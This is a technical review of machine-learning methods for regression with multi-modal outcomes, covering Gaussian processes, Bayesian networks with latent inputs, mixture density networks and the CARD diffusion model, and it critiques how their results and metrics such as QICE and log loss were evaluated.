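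Each member of a standard deep ensemble outputs a mean and a variance. Winheim and colleagues left deep ensembles out of their two-branch test because they expected them to fail in the same way as the Bayesian network. They did not test this prediction, but it follows directly from the Gaussian log loss used to train each member, which can match only the mean and variance of the outcomes.

The paper's own method, DENSE, shows that ensembles can fail on two-branch data because of the loss, not because they are ensembles. Each member outputs a single number, and all members train together. The loss measures the distance between two clouds of points: the training pairs of input and outcome, and the ensemble's pairs of input and prediction. If every member predicted the midpoint, the clouds would not match. With two members, each followed a different branch. With more members, several share a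 branch and represent its spread.

In the two-branch test, DENSE scored a log loss of 354 (summed over the data), close to the 350 of LipNet, an earlier method that outputs several sample values from one network. LipNet trained in 2.7 seconds and DENSE in 29. DENSE can also get stuck in poor solutions during training, and restarts only partly fix this. A more basic limitation is that members can now disagree either because there are two real outcomes or because there is too little data, and the method cannot distinguish these causes.

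### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process describes f through a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. For fixed kernel settings and noise variance σ², the posterior variance of f at x is

k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ,

where K holds the kernel values between training inputs and kₓ those between x and the training inputs. The training outcomes do not appear. They can affect the error bar only by changing the kernel settings or σ², which usually apply to the whole input range. A Gaussian process is therefore good at showing where data are scarce, but its epistemic error bar at x does not depend on whether the outcomes near x form one cluster or two.

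Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock (2026), in *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*, apply this to a missing yes/no variable that selects one of two functions. The standard posterior settles on what they call "a single compromise function". They keep the kernel and the normal noise but change the objective, following McLatchie and colleagues, who proposed minimising

average log loss of the Q-averaged prediction + KL(Q ‖ prior) / n.

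Averaging now happens before scoring. In the hormone example, the even split then does better, at 2.1 nats against 9.4 for θ = 16.

Lau and colleagues compute such a posterior by keeping 50 copies of the function. In each round, the algorithm randomly divides every observation's weight among the copies, giving larger shares to those that predict the observation well. It then redraws each copy using the standard Gaussian process formulas and that copy's share of the data, so different copies can fit different branches.

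Lau and colleagues generated two random curves that coincide near one input and diverge elsewhere, and assigned each observation to a curve by coin flip. They used datasets of 100, 200 and 400 points, with 20 random draws. The standard Gaussian process put most of its predicted density between the curves, while the predictively oriented version covered both curves and had a lower log loss. When the data came from one function with normal noise, the two versions converged as the sample grew, and Lau and colleagues recommend the standard process in that case.

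They also predicted traffic speeds on the San Jose freeway network from a limited number of sensors. As the training sensors increased from 200 to 275, the standard process's log loss fell only from 1.13 to 1.11, while the new version's fell from 1.00 to 0.89. The predicted means were almost identical, so nearly all of the difference in log loss comes from the spread. The standard process gave nearly the same standard deviation everywhere except where sensors were sparse. This is good evidence that its noise model was wrong, although the error may be in how the spread varies between roads rather than in the number of peaks. On 16 common regression datasets, the new version usually had the lower log loss. It tied on two, where further checks suggested the standard model was about right.

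The method needs more computation, because the work grows with the number of copies. It also has to estimate σ on held-out data. If σ were estimated on the training data, it would shrink towards zero, because the 50 copies can between them pass close to every point.

Other researchers keep Bayes' rule but change the model, for example by mixing several Gaussian processes. *Beyond What's Normal* (Whitehead, 2025) presents a related process whose predictive distribution is itself bimodal and which has the same computational complexity as ordinary Gaussian process regression.

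### Several peaks from too little information

A model's prediction can have several peaks even when the outcome has only one. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, assume data from a single function plus normal noise and find Bayesian networks whose predictions have more than one peak.

The calculation is exact because the network's inner weights are limited to a finite list of candidate settings, 200,000 random ones in the main experiment. For each candidate, the last layer is a linear regression with a known normal posterior. The prediction is then a mixture of 200,000 bell curves, with more weight on candidates that fit the data better. When several candidates fit about equally well but disagree at a new input, the mixture can have a peak for each. With 10 input variables, as many as 98% of the candidates contributed noticeably. With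 more input variables, and about as many observations as last-layer weights, often only one did.

Fisher and Marzouk caution that a continuous range of weights might fill the gaps between the peaks. Even then, a method that kept only one good candidate would understate the uncertainty.

Repeated measurements at the same input would show whether the peaks in a prediction come from uncertainty about the weights or from the outcome itself. If they come from uncertainty about the weights, the measurements will cluster around one value, and the other peaks should disappear once the model trains on them. Otherwise, the measurements will keep falling in both places. In a model of the form y = f(x; W) + e with normal e, each setting of the weights W predicts a single peak, so any further peaks in the average over settings must come from differences between their predictions.

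More data does not always remove that disagreement if the network grows too. In a second experiment, Fisher and Marzouk constructed 1,000 candidates with identical training error. The predictive distribution did not narrow when the sample size, the number of inputs and the network's width grew in proportion.

### Adding an unobserved input

A more direct repair gives the network a stand-in for the missing covariate. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, use the model

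y = f(x, z; W) + e, with z ~ N(0, γ) and normal e.

Each case has its own unobserved value of z. Because z passes through the network, simple noise can become a complicated distribution. For the hormone data, f could return 12 when z is negative and 20 when it is positive, which gives two peaks from a single setting of W. The network is trained to fit the whole distribution. Training on squared loss would instead make it ignore z, as it would any random input. To predict a new case, we draw z from N(0, γ), because we have no evidence about its value.

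The model allows a split of the total uncertainty by entropy, written H:

H(y | x) = E_W[H(y | x, W)] + I(y; W).

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average entropy that remains when the weights are known. The second term, the mutual information between the outcome y and the weights W, serves as the epistemic part. It measures how much learning y would reveal about W.

Two models of the hormone data can make the same two-peaked prediction, with a total entropy of 2.11 nats, but split that entropy differently into aleatoric and epistemic parts. If every setting of W predicts both peaks, all 2.11 nats are aleatoric. If half the settings predict only 12 and half only 20, 1.42 nats are aleatoric and 0.69 are epistemic. The predictively oriented posterior has the second structure even with unlimited data, so it would be wrong to treat its epistemic part as reducible, as is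 usually done.

Depeweg and colleagues also use the more common split by variance, which is less sensitive. If all the settings give a mean of 16 but some give one peak and others give two, the epistemic part of the variance is zero, while the mutual information is above zero.

In their bimodal test, the outcome is 10 sin(x) or 10 cos(x) with equal probability, plus noise, and there are many training points on the left and few on the right. The network learned both curves. It correctly gave the lowest aleatoric uncertainty near the point where the curves cross, and its epistemic uncertainty correctly rose to the right, where data were scarce.

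The paper then used the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for active learning, in which the model chooses the inputs where it will get new data. The model picked the inputs with the most epistemic uncertainty, since more data would not reduce the aleatoric uncertainty. After 150 rounds on the bimodal problem, the log loss was 2.04 with this rule, 2.06 when choosing by total uncertainty, and 2.86 for a Gaussian process. Nearly all of the improvement over the Gaussian process came from having the right output distribution. The split hardly mattered, because total and epistemic uncertainty were high in the same places. It helped more on a simulated system with both two-peaked and uneven noise, where the log loss was −1.18 with the split and −0.57 without.

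Depeweg and colleagues also used the two kinds of uncertainty in control, training controllers on recorded data with separate penalties for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty about future costs, which a single merged error bar would not allow. In a simulator of industrial equipment, a controller trained with no penalty performed much worse than its model predicted. Penalising only epistemic uncertainty gave the best balance between cost and this mismatch, and adding an aleatoric penalty made results worse. In a wind turbine simulator, however, the best controllers penalised aleatoric uncertainty, probably because turbulence raises costs there.

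### When z and the weights trade places

The repair has a weakness. Different combinations of z and W can explain the training data equally well, so the data cannot identify which is correct. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, show this with a network of one unit whose output depends only on W(x + z). For any non-zero constant C, replace W with W/C and each z with (C − 1)x + Cz. Then

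(W/C)(x + (C − 1)x + Cz) = W(x + z),

and the fit to every training point is unchanged.

Ordinary networks also have interchangeable weights, but swapping two hidden units, for example, leaves the function unchanged, whereas here the function changes. Suppose the true W is 1, z has variance 1 and the average of x² is 4. With C = 0.8, the new z values have a mean square of only 0.8, which makes them more probable under the prior for z by about 0.1 nats per observation, or 100 nats over 1,000 observations. A prior on the single number W can hardly offset that, so the joint posterior over W and all the z values peaks at W = 1.25. For a new case, z is drawn from the prior and no longer compensates for the larger W, so every output is 25% too large.

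Yacoby and colleagues prove that this bias persists however much data one collects, because each new observation adds another unknown z. They extend the result to networks with one hidden layer. The proof concerns the peak of the joint posterior for W and z, but predictions use the posterior for W alone, after averaging over z. Yacoby and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether those predictions converge to the truth. Depeweg and colleagues found that their preferred approximation gave an uncertainty split similar to that of a much slower sampling method, while standard variational inference did not. The objection is therefore strongest against fast approximations, which large networks need.

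On the sine and cosine data, variational inference did poorly in four of five random datasets. The solution with the best value of the training objective fitted the data badly and put probability where there were no outcomes. Here z has to act as a yes/no switch, which the normal approximation for each z describes poorly.

The proposed remedy enforces two assumptions that the faulty solutions violate: that z is independent of x, and that the z values together follow their prior. Training starts from an ordinary fitted network with every z centred on zero, then adds a penalty for breaking either assumption. On one dataset with input-dependent noise, the remedy lowered the log loss from 2.34 to 1.97, while an ordinary Bayesian network without z scored 2.31. The remedy beat standard variational inference on all five synthetic datasets.

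The sine and cosine data were not among those five. The remedy mainly helps training avoid poor local solutions, but on the two-branch data the solution that scored best on the objective was a bad one. For that problem, Yacoby and colleagues suggest a more flexible approximation to the posterior, which may require a lot of computation. They do not consider their method ready for safety-critical use.

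## Inverse problems with two right answers: mixture density networks

A forward problem runs from cause to effect, for example from the joint angles of a robot arm to the position of its hand. An inverse problem runs from effect to cause. Different causes can produce the same effect, so it can have several correct answers even when the forward process involves no randomness. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) showed that ordinary networks fail on two such problems and proposed a network that predicts several bell curves instead of one.

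### A robot arm and an inverted curve

The arm moves in a plane and has two links, of lengths 0.8 and 0.2. With shoulder angle θ₁ and elbow angle θ₂, the hand is at

x₁ = 0.8 cos θ₁ − 0.2 cos(θ₁ + θ₂), x₂ = 0.8 sin θ₁ − 0.2 sin(θ₁ + θ₂),

and the arm is straight when θ₂ = 180°. The network has to predict the two angles from the hand's position. The arm can reach many positions in two ways, with its elbow up or down.

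For example, the angles (55.9°, 120°) and (34.1°, 240°) both put the hand at the target (0.648, 0.648), which is 0.917 from the shoulder. Their average, (45°, 180°), is a straight arm, which puts the hand at (0.707, 0.707). That misses the target by 0.083, about 8% of the arm's full length. The average is also a straight arm at every other position with two solutions, because the two elbow angles lie equally far on either side of 180°. Bishop drew the training angles uniformly at random, which makes the two solutions equally likely where both are allowed, so the conditional mean is this average.

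Bishop trained networks on 1,000 examples to minimize squared error. The best network had a root-mean-square error of 0.0578, with the largest errors where both elbow positions were possible.

Recording the elbow position would make the answer unique, just as recording the group did for the hormone data. But for the arm, either valid answer works. An arm that always keeps its elbow up reaches every target that can be reached that way, whereas always answering 12 for the hormone level is wrong about half the people.

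Bishop's other example is the curve

x = y + 0.3 sin(2πy) + noise,

with y between 0 and 1 and the noise uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. A small network easily learns x from y. Learning y from x is harder because the curve folds back on itself. At x = 0.35, for instance, y lies either between 0.09 and 0.18 or between 0.56 and 0.75. The conditional mean is 0.49, in the gap.

### The mixture density network

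A mixture density network predicts a weighted sum of K bell curves, called components:

q(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) N(y; μₖ(x), σₖ(x)²).

One network computes all the weights πₖ, centres μₖ and widths σₖ from the input. It can output any real numbers, so the weights and widths need a conversion. The softmax function turns raw outputs a₁, …, a_K into positive weights that sum to one,

πₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ),

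and an exponential, σₖ = exp(sₖ), keeps each width positive. The centres need no conversion. Training minimises the log loss, −log q(y | x), and with K = 1 this is the normal model with input-dependent noise.

For the arm, Bishop used two components, which required eight outputs: two weights, two widths and two centres with two angles each. The positioning error fell from 0.0578 to 0.0053. For the curve, three components gave a good fit, and the network produced one peak or several by changing the weights.

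Given x = 0.5, every y between about 0.15 and 0.85 is equally likely. Without noise there would be three answers, at about 0.21, 0.50 and 0.79, but the stated noise is just wide enough to fill the gaps between them. Bishop judged that the network had correctly found three peaks at this x. Those peaks approximate a flat distribution, so peaks in a fitted mixture don't prove that the data has peaks.

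### Reading off a single answer

Many applications need a single value, and Bishop describes several ways to get one from the mixture. One is the mean, Σₖ πₖμₖ, but it brings back the original problem of the straight arm.

The highest peak of the density is a likely value, but a narrow component can have a high peak and little probability. Suppose the first component has weight 0.2 and width 0.1, and the second has weight 0.8 and width 1. The first peak is 2.5 times as high as the second, although four fifths of the outcomes come from the second component. Bishop warns that widths can be artificially small where data are sparse, and suggests using the centre of the component with the largest weight when the branches are well separated.

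That choice discards information about how close the weights were, since weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give the same answer as 0.99 and 0.01. The answer also jumps wherever the largest weight changes from one component to another. For the arm, the true weights are equal wherever both solutions are allowed, so small fitting errors determine which solution is chosen, and the elbow could suddenly flip while the arm follows a smooth path.

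To draw a random sample from the mixture, we pick a component according to the weights and then draw from its bell curve. Many such samples preserve the variety of outcomes, but a single sample does not show the alternatives, and its expected squared error is twice that of the mean, as in the hormone example.

### Why these networks are hard to train

The difficulty comes from how the components share the data. The responsibility of component k for an observed outcome y is the probability, under the current model, that this component produced it:

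rₖ = πₖ N(y; μₖ, σₖ²) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(y; μⱼ, σⱼ²).

The gradient of the log loss with respect to the centre μₖ is rₖ(μₖ − y)/σₖ². A component that starts far from the data has a responsibility rₖ near zero for every point, so its centre hardly moves and the component may never contribute to the fit.

Components that start close together, by contrast, share every point almost equally, so they all move towards the overall mean and together form one broad bell. In the hormone example, the best single bell has a log loss 0.72 nats above the true distribution's. Moving two equal components from 16 to 15 and 17, with the total variance unchanged, lowers the loss by only about 0.0006 nats. Training can therefore look finished before the components have separated.

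In *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026) address this collapse by rescaling the gradient. Their method measures the size of a training step by how much it changes each component's distribution. For a component's centre, this replaces the gradient above with (rₖ/πₖ)(μₖ − y), so a large width or a small weight no longer slows the component down. In a test with two bell curves in two dimensions, ordinary training covered both with one component, while the new method separated them. They report that it converges up to ten times faster, with almost no extra computation.

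*Guidance Without Labels* (2026) describes components collapsing to zero weight as a common failure when a mixture has many of them. A simpler remedy, used in that paper, is to start with widths far larger than the spread of the data, so that all components initially share every point equally. The widths then shrink as the centres move onto the data.

Widths can also become too small. If a component centres on a single training point and keeps narrowing, the density there grows without limit and the training loss keeps falling. Bishop's exponential keeps the width above zero but still allows it to get very close. *Deep Learning Framework for Enhanced Neutrino Reconstruction of Single-line Events* (2025), which concerns the ANTARES neutrino telescope, adds a small constant to the width for numerical stability, even though its model uses only one bell curve per quantity. *Estimating Spectrum-Free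 Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* (2026) combines a minimum width with a schedule that adjusts how sharply the softmax separates the weights during the first half of training. An earlier paper, *Regularisation of Mixture Density Networks* (Hjorth and Nabney, 1999), developed a Bayesian method as a safeguard and compared it with stopping training early.

The number of components seems to matter less, as long as there are enough. Bishop found that surplus components did not significantly reduce performance. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, tried 1 to 16 components on a similar inverted curve with 1,000 training points, and performance levelled off at about five. Surplus components usually received almost no weight, though some overlapped with others, which makes it harder to interpret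 each component as a separate outcome.

### Matching the spread of a whole batch

*Beyond the Mean* avoids mixtures altogether. Its network outputs one number per input, and the loss adds a penalty when the predictions in a training batch are distributed differently from the true outcomes in that batch. One version of the penalty uses the Wasserstein distance,

∫ |F_pred(t) − F_obs(t)| dt,

where the two functions are the cumulative distributions of the predictions and the outcomes. Another version, the Cramér distance, squares the difference. A weight α sets the penalty's importance relative to the root-mean-square error (RMSE).

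A network can satisfy the penalty without predicting the right distribution at each input. In the hormone example, it could predict 12 for half the people and 20 for the rest, with no information about which group anyone belongs to. No prediction would then indicate that the other value was equally possible.

The experiments cover 17 datasets. The baselines are a mixture network with five components, a normal distribution with input-dependent noise, quantile regression and plain squared error. Two of the datasets are synthetic: a noisy square, from which the network must recover a positive or negative root, and a noisy circle. Averaged over these two, the RMSE was 2.62 for the Wasserstein loss with a tuned α, 2.70 for squared error, 3.65 for the Wasserstein loss with α = 1, and 3.82 for the mixture. The paper attributes the mixture's result to "severe optimization instability".

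The arithmetic suggests a simpler explanation. In both datasets the two branches are mirror images, so the conditional mean is always zero, and predicting zero gives an average RMSE of about 2.64. Choosing a branch at random, even with perfect knowledge of where both are, multiplies this by √2, to about 3.73. The mixture and the new loss with α = 1 both score close to that figure. The tuned version scores close to the conditional mean, and the paper warns that tuning can lower α and pull the model back towards the mean. Each synthetic dataset also includes an irrelevant random input, which the network could use to pick a branch.

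On real tabular data with two peaks, the mixture helped little. Its RMSE was 0.525, against 0.346 for squared error and 0.330 for the tuned Wasserstein loss. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ (lower is better), was 0.300, close to the Wasserstein loss's 0.306. On bike-rental data with three peaks, however, the mixture had the lowest divergence and the lowest RMSE, 0.069 against 0.088 for the best of the new losses. The paper's claim that its method "strictly dominates" mixture networks therefore does not hold on every dataset.

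The motivating application was to predict how badly an image classifier would do on each image. On the four image datasets whose outcomes had two peaks, the Wasserstein loss with α = 1 had a divergence of 0.301, compared with 0.320 for the mixture and 0.552 for squared error. But the outcomes had been scaled to a variance of one, so always predicting the average would give an RMSE of about 1. All the methods did worse, with RMSEs from 1.114 for squared error to 1.254 for the mixture. The model trained with the Wasserstein loss reproduced the overall split between easy and hard images, but this is weak evidence that it could predict which images were hard.

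Choosing test data by their overall histogram has a related problem. Two peaks in the histogram may disappear once the inputs are known, as they do in the hormone data when sex is recorded. A multi-modal model is needed only when the peaks remain at a given input.

### Quantiles and bins instead of bell curves

*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), from Google and Google DeepMind, proposes two other output formats. QR-VBLL predicts 100 quantiles of the outcome, and CR-VBLL divides the outcome's range into 40 bins and predicts a probability for each. Both can represent several peaks without a preset number of bell curves. They also put a probability distribution over the weights of the network's last layer, which makes it possible to estimate epistemic uncertainty with formulas in a single pass instead of running many networks.

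The tests used two datasets on how much of each short video people watched, WeChat and KuaiRec, and a dataset of Uber rides. To compare all the methods, the researchers calculated log loss over ten equal bins:

| Method | WeChat | KuaiRec | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 2.17 | 1.51 | 2.68 |
| SNGP (normal, distance-aware) | 2.27 | 1.75 | 1.87 |
| Mixture of five bell curves | 1.95 | 1.29 | 4.01 |
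| QR-VBLL | 1.96 | 1.37 | 1.78 |
| CR-VBLL | 1.92 | 1.39 | 1.78 |

The mixture had the best log loss on KuaiRec and by far the worst on Uber. A forecast that gave all ten bins the same probability would score log 10, or 2.30, and both the mixture and the plain normal distribution did worse than that on Uber.

Overconfidence on the sparse Uber data seems to have contributed much more to the failure than the missing peaks did. SNGP also predicts a single normal distribution, but it is designed to be less certain about inputs unlike its training data, and it scored 1.87, close to the best result.

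The mixture had a worse CRPS than the normal distribution on all three datasets. On KuaiRec it was slightly worse, at 0.212 against 0.209, despite the mixture's much better log loss. QR-VBLL and CR-VBLL had a better CRPS than both on every dataset. On WeChat, the mixture also predicted the mean poorly, with an RMSE of 1.25 against about 0.76 for the new methods.

The uncertainty estimates were also used to choose which training examples to label. On WeChat, 560,000 examples chosen this way gave a log loss of 2.021, compared with 2.026 for 800,000 random ones. The methods so far handle only one outcome at a time, and choosing between quantiles and bins still depends on rules of thumb for each dataset.

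### Mixtures against flow matching on scientific data

Guilhoto and colleagues argue for using mixtures in science, where datasets are often small and a few distinct outcomes are common. They compare mixtures with conditional flow matching, a relative of the diffusion models that generate images. A flow model starts with random noise and moves it step by step to a possible outcome. This can produce very complicated distributions, but the movement is continuous, so one connected cloud of noise cannot split cleanly into two, and some probability remains between the peaks. Prediction is also slower, typically taking 20 to 100 network evaluations instead of one.

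One test uses an inverted curve like Bishop's. Another uses the equation dx/dt = r + x², where the missing covariate r determines whether x settles or grows without limit. The model receives only the starting value and must predict the next 20 time steps. The table gives the average log loss over 12 training runs.

| Training examples | Curve: mixture | Curve: flow | Equation: mixture | Equation: flow |
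|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.73 | 16.71 | 87.3 | 665.9 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 1.36 | 50.6 | 16.1 |
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 3.4 | −9.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.00 | −5.5 | −12.8 |
| 10,000 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −13.9 | −14.0 |

The mixture won with very little data, as the paper argues it should. But the flow model overtook it at 500 examples on the curve and at 200 on the equation, although the paper recommends mixtures for anything under 10,000 examples. The win at 50 examples is also less useful than it looks, because both models did worse on the curve than a forecast that ignored the input. That forecast would have a log loss of log 3, or 1.10, since the unknown is uniform on an interval of length 3.

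The ranking also depends on the size of the network. With a smaller network on the curve problem, the two models were almost equal at 100 and 200 examples, and the mixture was ahead from 1,000 onwards. Guilhoto and colleagues show that the flow model leaves too much probability between the branches even with 10,000 examples, but with the larger network it still had a slightly better log loss than the mixture.

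Mixtures beat the flow model by 0.9 to 2.1 nats in three versions of a simulation in which a particle is pulled towards up to three fixed bodies. Different components learned the paths to different bodies, so the weights showed how the particle's likely destination depended on its starting point. The flow model does not provide this information directly.

The last test was the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, with noise added to the observations. When a network trained on squared error predicted many steps in a row, its paths drifted outwards. Replacing its output with a mixture reduced the distance between the simulated and true distributions of positions by a factor of 27, and adding a memory of earlier steps roughly halved the remaining distance. Guilhoto and colleagues credit the mixture output for the first improvement. But they did not test a single bell curve with input-dependent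 noise, so the improvement may come from adding randomness at each step rather than from having several peaks.

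## Predicting the whole distribution: CARD and TabPFN

CARD (classification and regression diffusion) is the model that Han and colleagues motivated with the hormone example. It is a diffusion model, like many image generators, and turns random noise into samples of the outcome. Unlike a mixture density network, which assumes that the outcome's distribution is a weighted sum of bell curves, CARD assumes no particular shape. TabPFN, a model for tabular data from Prior Labs, divides the outcome's range into many small intervals and predicts a probability for each.

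### How CARD generates an outcome

Training starts with an ordinary network f, which learns the conditional mean by minimising squared error and then stays fixed. A second network learns to remove noise from outcomes. To create its training examples, CARD takes a true outcome y₀ and mixes it with noise. The noisy value after t of 1,000 steps is

yₜ = √aₜ · y₀ + (1 − √aₜ) · f(x) + √(1 − aₜ) · ε, with ε ~ N(0, 1).

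The preset number aₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to about 0.00004 at the last. As it falls, the centre of yₜ moves from the true outcome y₀ to the predicted mean f(x), and the noise grows. At the last step, only 0.6% of that distance remains, so yₜ is practically a draw from a normal distribution centred on f(x).

The second network, ε_θ, receives the noisy value and estimates the noise in it. Its loss is

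(ε − ε_θ(x, yₜ, f(x), t))²,

averaged over training cases, random steps t and random noise ε.

To predict, CARD runs the process backwards. It draws a starting value from N(f(x), 1). At each step, the network estimates the noise, and rearranging the first formula gives an estimate of the original outcome:

ŷ₀ = (yₜ − (1 − √aₜ) f(x) − √(1 − aₜ) ε_θ) / √aₜ.

The next value is a weighted combination of ŷ₀, yₜ and f(x), plus a little fresh noise. After 1,000 steps, this produces one sampled outcome. For each input, Han and colleagues draw 1,000 samples, which takes a million evaluations of the network.

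CARD can produce two peaks with squared loss because its input yₜ is partly made from the outcome. The random input to Chen's network was unrelated to the outcome, so squared loss made the network ignore it.

In the hormone example, two equal groups are centred on 12 and 20. Suppose the levels are rescaled to mean zero and variance one, and yₜ = 1. When aₜ is 0.01, yₜ is almost pure noise. The chance that it came from the upper group is 55%, and the best estimate of the original level is 16.4, close to the midpoint. When aₜ is 0.9, that chance is over 99.99% and the best estimate is 20.1. The network predicts an average at every step, but late in the process the average covers only one group. The starting value and the fresh noise determine which group a sample ends up in.

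Han and Zhou (2024) explain in *Diffusion Boosted Trees* that, in general, the best noise estimate is proportional to the slope of the log density of the noisy outcomes. Each step therefore moves the sample towards values that are more common at that noise level.

The number of steps affects the predicted spread much more than the predicted mean. On the Boston house-price dataset, Han and colleagues got an RMSE of 2.61 with 1,000 steps and 2.63 with only 10, but the share of outcomes inside the 95% intervals fell from 93% to 78%.

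CARD estimates only aleatoric uncertainty. It uses a single network with fixed weights, so its samples do not show whether the training data were too sparse to support the prediction.

### QICE, a finer check of coverage

An interval can have the right coverage overall while missing too few outcomes on one side and too many on the other. Han and colleagues designed the quantile interval coverage error, or QICE, to detect this.

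For each input, the method sorts the model's samples and divides them into ten equally large groups, which gives ten ranges of the outcome. If the model is right, each range should contain a tenth of the true outcomes. Let rₘ be the share of all test outcomes that fall in the m-th range for their own input. Then

QICE = (|r₁ − 0.1| + … + |r₁₀ − 0.1|) / 10.

The best QICE is 0, and the worst is 18%, which occurs when every outcome falls in the same range. QICE is the average distance between the bars of a ten-bar PIT histogram and their correct height.

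QICE detects the wrong shape in the hormone example. The best single bell curve passes a coverage check at 74%, but its QICE is 9.3%. Two of the curve's ten ranges contain 60% of the people, and the two ranges next to the mean contain less than 0.2%.

However, QICE pools all the inputs, as any PIT histogram does. In the invented dataset of children and adults, a model that ignores age and predicts the overall distribution for everyone has a QICE of zero, even though it gives every child a 25% chance of a level near 20. A later section describes an astronomy test in which a model that ignores its inputs does well on averaged calibration.

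QICE does not measure sharpness either. Han and Zhou built a version of CARD from decision trees and tested it on data with 10% of the covariate values deleted at random. On one dataset, Kin8nm, the RMSE almost doubled, from 7.0 to 13.6, while QICE stayed at 1.3%. The forecasts were much less informative but still calibrated on average.

Log loss is strictly proper, but QICE is not, because many wrong models can have a QICE of zero. Han and colleagues nonetheless describe QICE as a generalised version of log loss that works for distributions of any shape.

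### Eight toy tasks

Han and colleagues first tested CARD on eight synthetic problems with 10,240 points each. In five, the outcome's distribution has one peak at each input: a straight line, a quadratic, a sine curve, and two curves whose noise grows with the outcome. The other three have several peaks: an inverted sine curve like Bishop's, eight clusters of points, and a noisy circle.

CARD handled all three multi-modal tasks well. Its QICE was between 0.60% and 0.71%, only slightly worse than the 0.48% to 0.55% on four of the single-peaked tasks. Its 95% intervals contained about 96% of outcomes. Its worst QICE, 1.31%, was on a single-peaked task, a steep cubic curve with outcomes ranging from 0 to over 1,200.

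A trace of the usual problem remains on the circle. At most inputs, the outcome is near the top or the bottom of the circle, with nothing in between. In the run the paper examines in detail, the largest error was in the fifth of the ten ranges, next to the middle of the distribution, where the gap is.

These results are good evidence that CARD can learn a distribution with several peaks when it has thousands of examples and a single covariate. The paper reports no scores for other methods on these tasks, so the results do not show that CARD is better than, say, a mixture density network.

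CARD does less well when boundaries are sharp and data is scarce. Han and Zhou tested CARD on a problem whose outcomes form separate blocks in different ranges of the input. With a fifth of the original data, CARD's samples blurred the blocks together, while samples from the tree version kept them separate. A neural network is a smooth function of its inputs, so it tends to fill in the space between neighbouring regions, whereas a tree divides the inputs at fixed thresholds.

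### Ten real datasets

Han and colleagues tested CARD on real data using ten standard regression datasets from the UCI repository, on subjects such as house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. They compared it with two Bayesian neural network methods (PBP and MC Dropout), deep ensembles, and GCDS, another model that generates samples. CARD had the best RMSE on nine datasets, the best log loss on eight and the best QICE on five.

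Some of the test sets are so small that they inflate the QICE results. Each yacht test set has only 31 cases, which cannot fall evenly into ten ranges. Even a perfect forecast would have an average QICE of about 4.2% on this dataset. Averaging over many random splits does not remove this effect, because QICE uses absolute errors, which cannot cancel. The last column below gives the estimated QICE of a perfect forecast for each test set's size, assuming independent cases.

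| Dataset | Test cases | CARD | Best rival | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 31 | 8.0% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Boston | 51 | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Energy | 77 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Concrete | 103 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Wine | 160 | 3.4% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Kin8nm | 819 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Power | 957 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Naval | 1,193 | 0.8% | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| Protein | 4,573 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
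| Year | about 51,500 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

On Boston and Concrete, CARD and the best competing method both score about as well as a perfect forecast would, so their ranking means little. CARD outperforms the other methods most clearly on Naval, Protein and Year, the three largest datasets. On Yacht, Energy and Wine, it is more than a percentage point worse than the best competing method. Han and Zhou later acknowledged that half of these datasets are relatively small and may not fairly reflect performance on measures such as QICE.

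### How the log loss was probably computed

Log loss requires a probability density, but CARD produces only samples, and Han and colleagues don't give a formula for getting a density from them. They criticise earlier work for computing log loss with a normal density, which assumes that every conditional distribution is normal. They then follow the same convention, using what they describe as summary statistics of the samples. For each input, they probably took the mean and variance of CARD's samples and computed log loss under a normal distribution with those values.

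Assuming a normal distribution is common. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025) does so "for simplicity" and because there is no argument for a specific alternative. Lightning UQ Box's *Classification and Regression Diffusion (CARD) Model*, a tutorial for a separate implementation of CARD, also assumes a normal distribution in one example and notes that the theory does not require it.

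If this reading is correct, finding several peaks could not have improved CARD's log loss. In the hormone example, a model that sampled the true distribution perfectly would score 2.84 nats, the same as the best single bell curve, while the true density would score 2.11. CARD's eight wins on log loss would then show that it predicted means and variances better than its rivals, which is useful but unrelated to the number of peaks.

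It is possible to compute a diffusion model's density. *Progressive Tempering Sampler with Diffusion* (2025) does this with a version of the reverse process that adds no fresh noise. Each starting value then leads to exactly one final value, and tracking how much the process stretches or squeezes values along the way gives the final density. With many output variables, the stretching has to be estimated with random numbers, which adds some error. For a single outcome, the stretching is one derivative, so a log loss that uses the full shape of CARD's predicted distribution should be practical.

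### Did several peaks cause the gains?

Han and colleagues motivate CARD with multi-modal outcomes, but they do not show that any of the ten real datasets has them. They note that it is very difficult to check whether real conditional distributions are normal, because with many covariates few cases share similar inputs. It is just as difficult to check whether these distributions have two peaks.

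CARD's nine wins on RMSE cannot come from representing several peaks, because a lower RMSE only means a better estimate of the conditional mean. Differences in size and training could explain the wins. Besides a separate mean network, CARD has a noise network with three layers of 128 units, trained by default for 5,000 passes through the data. The rivals had one or two layers of 50 or 100 units and trained for 40 to 1,000 passes. Han and colleagues tuned the rivals to match or beat previously published results, but did not make them the same size as CARD.

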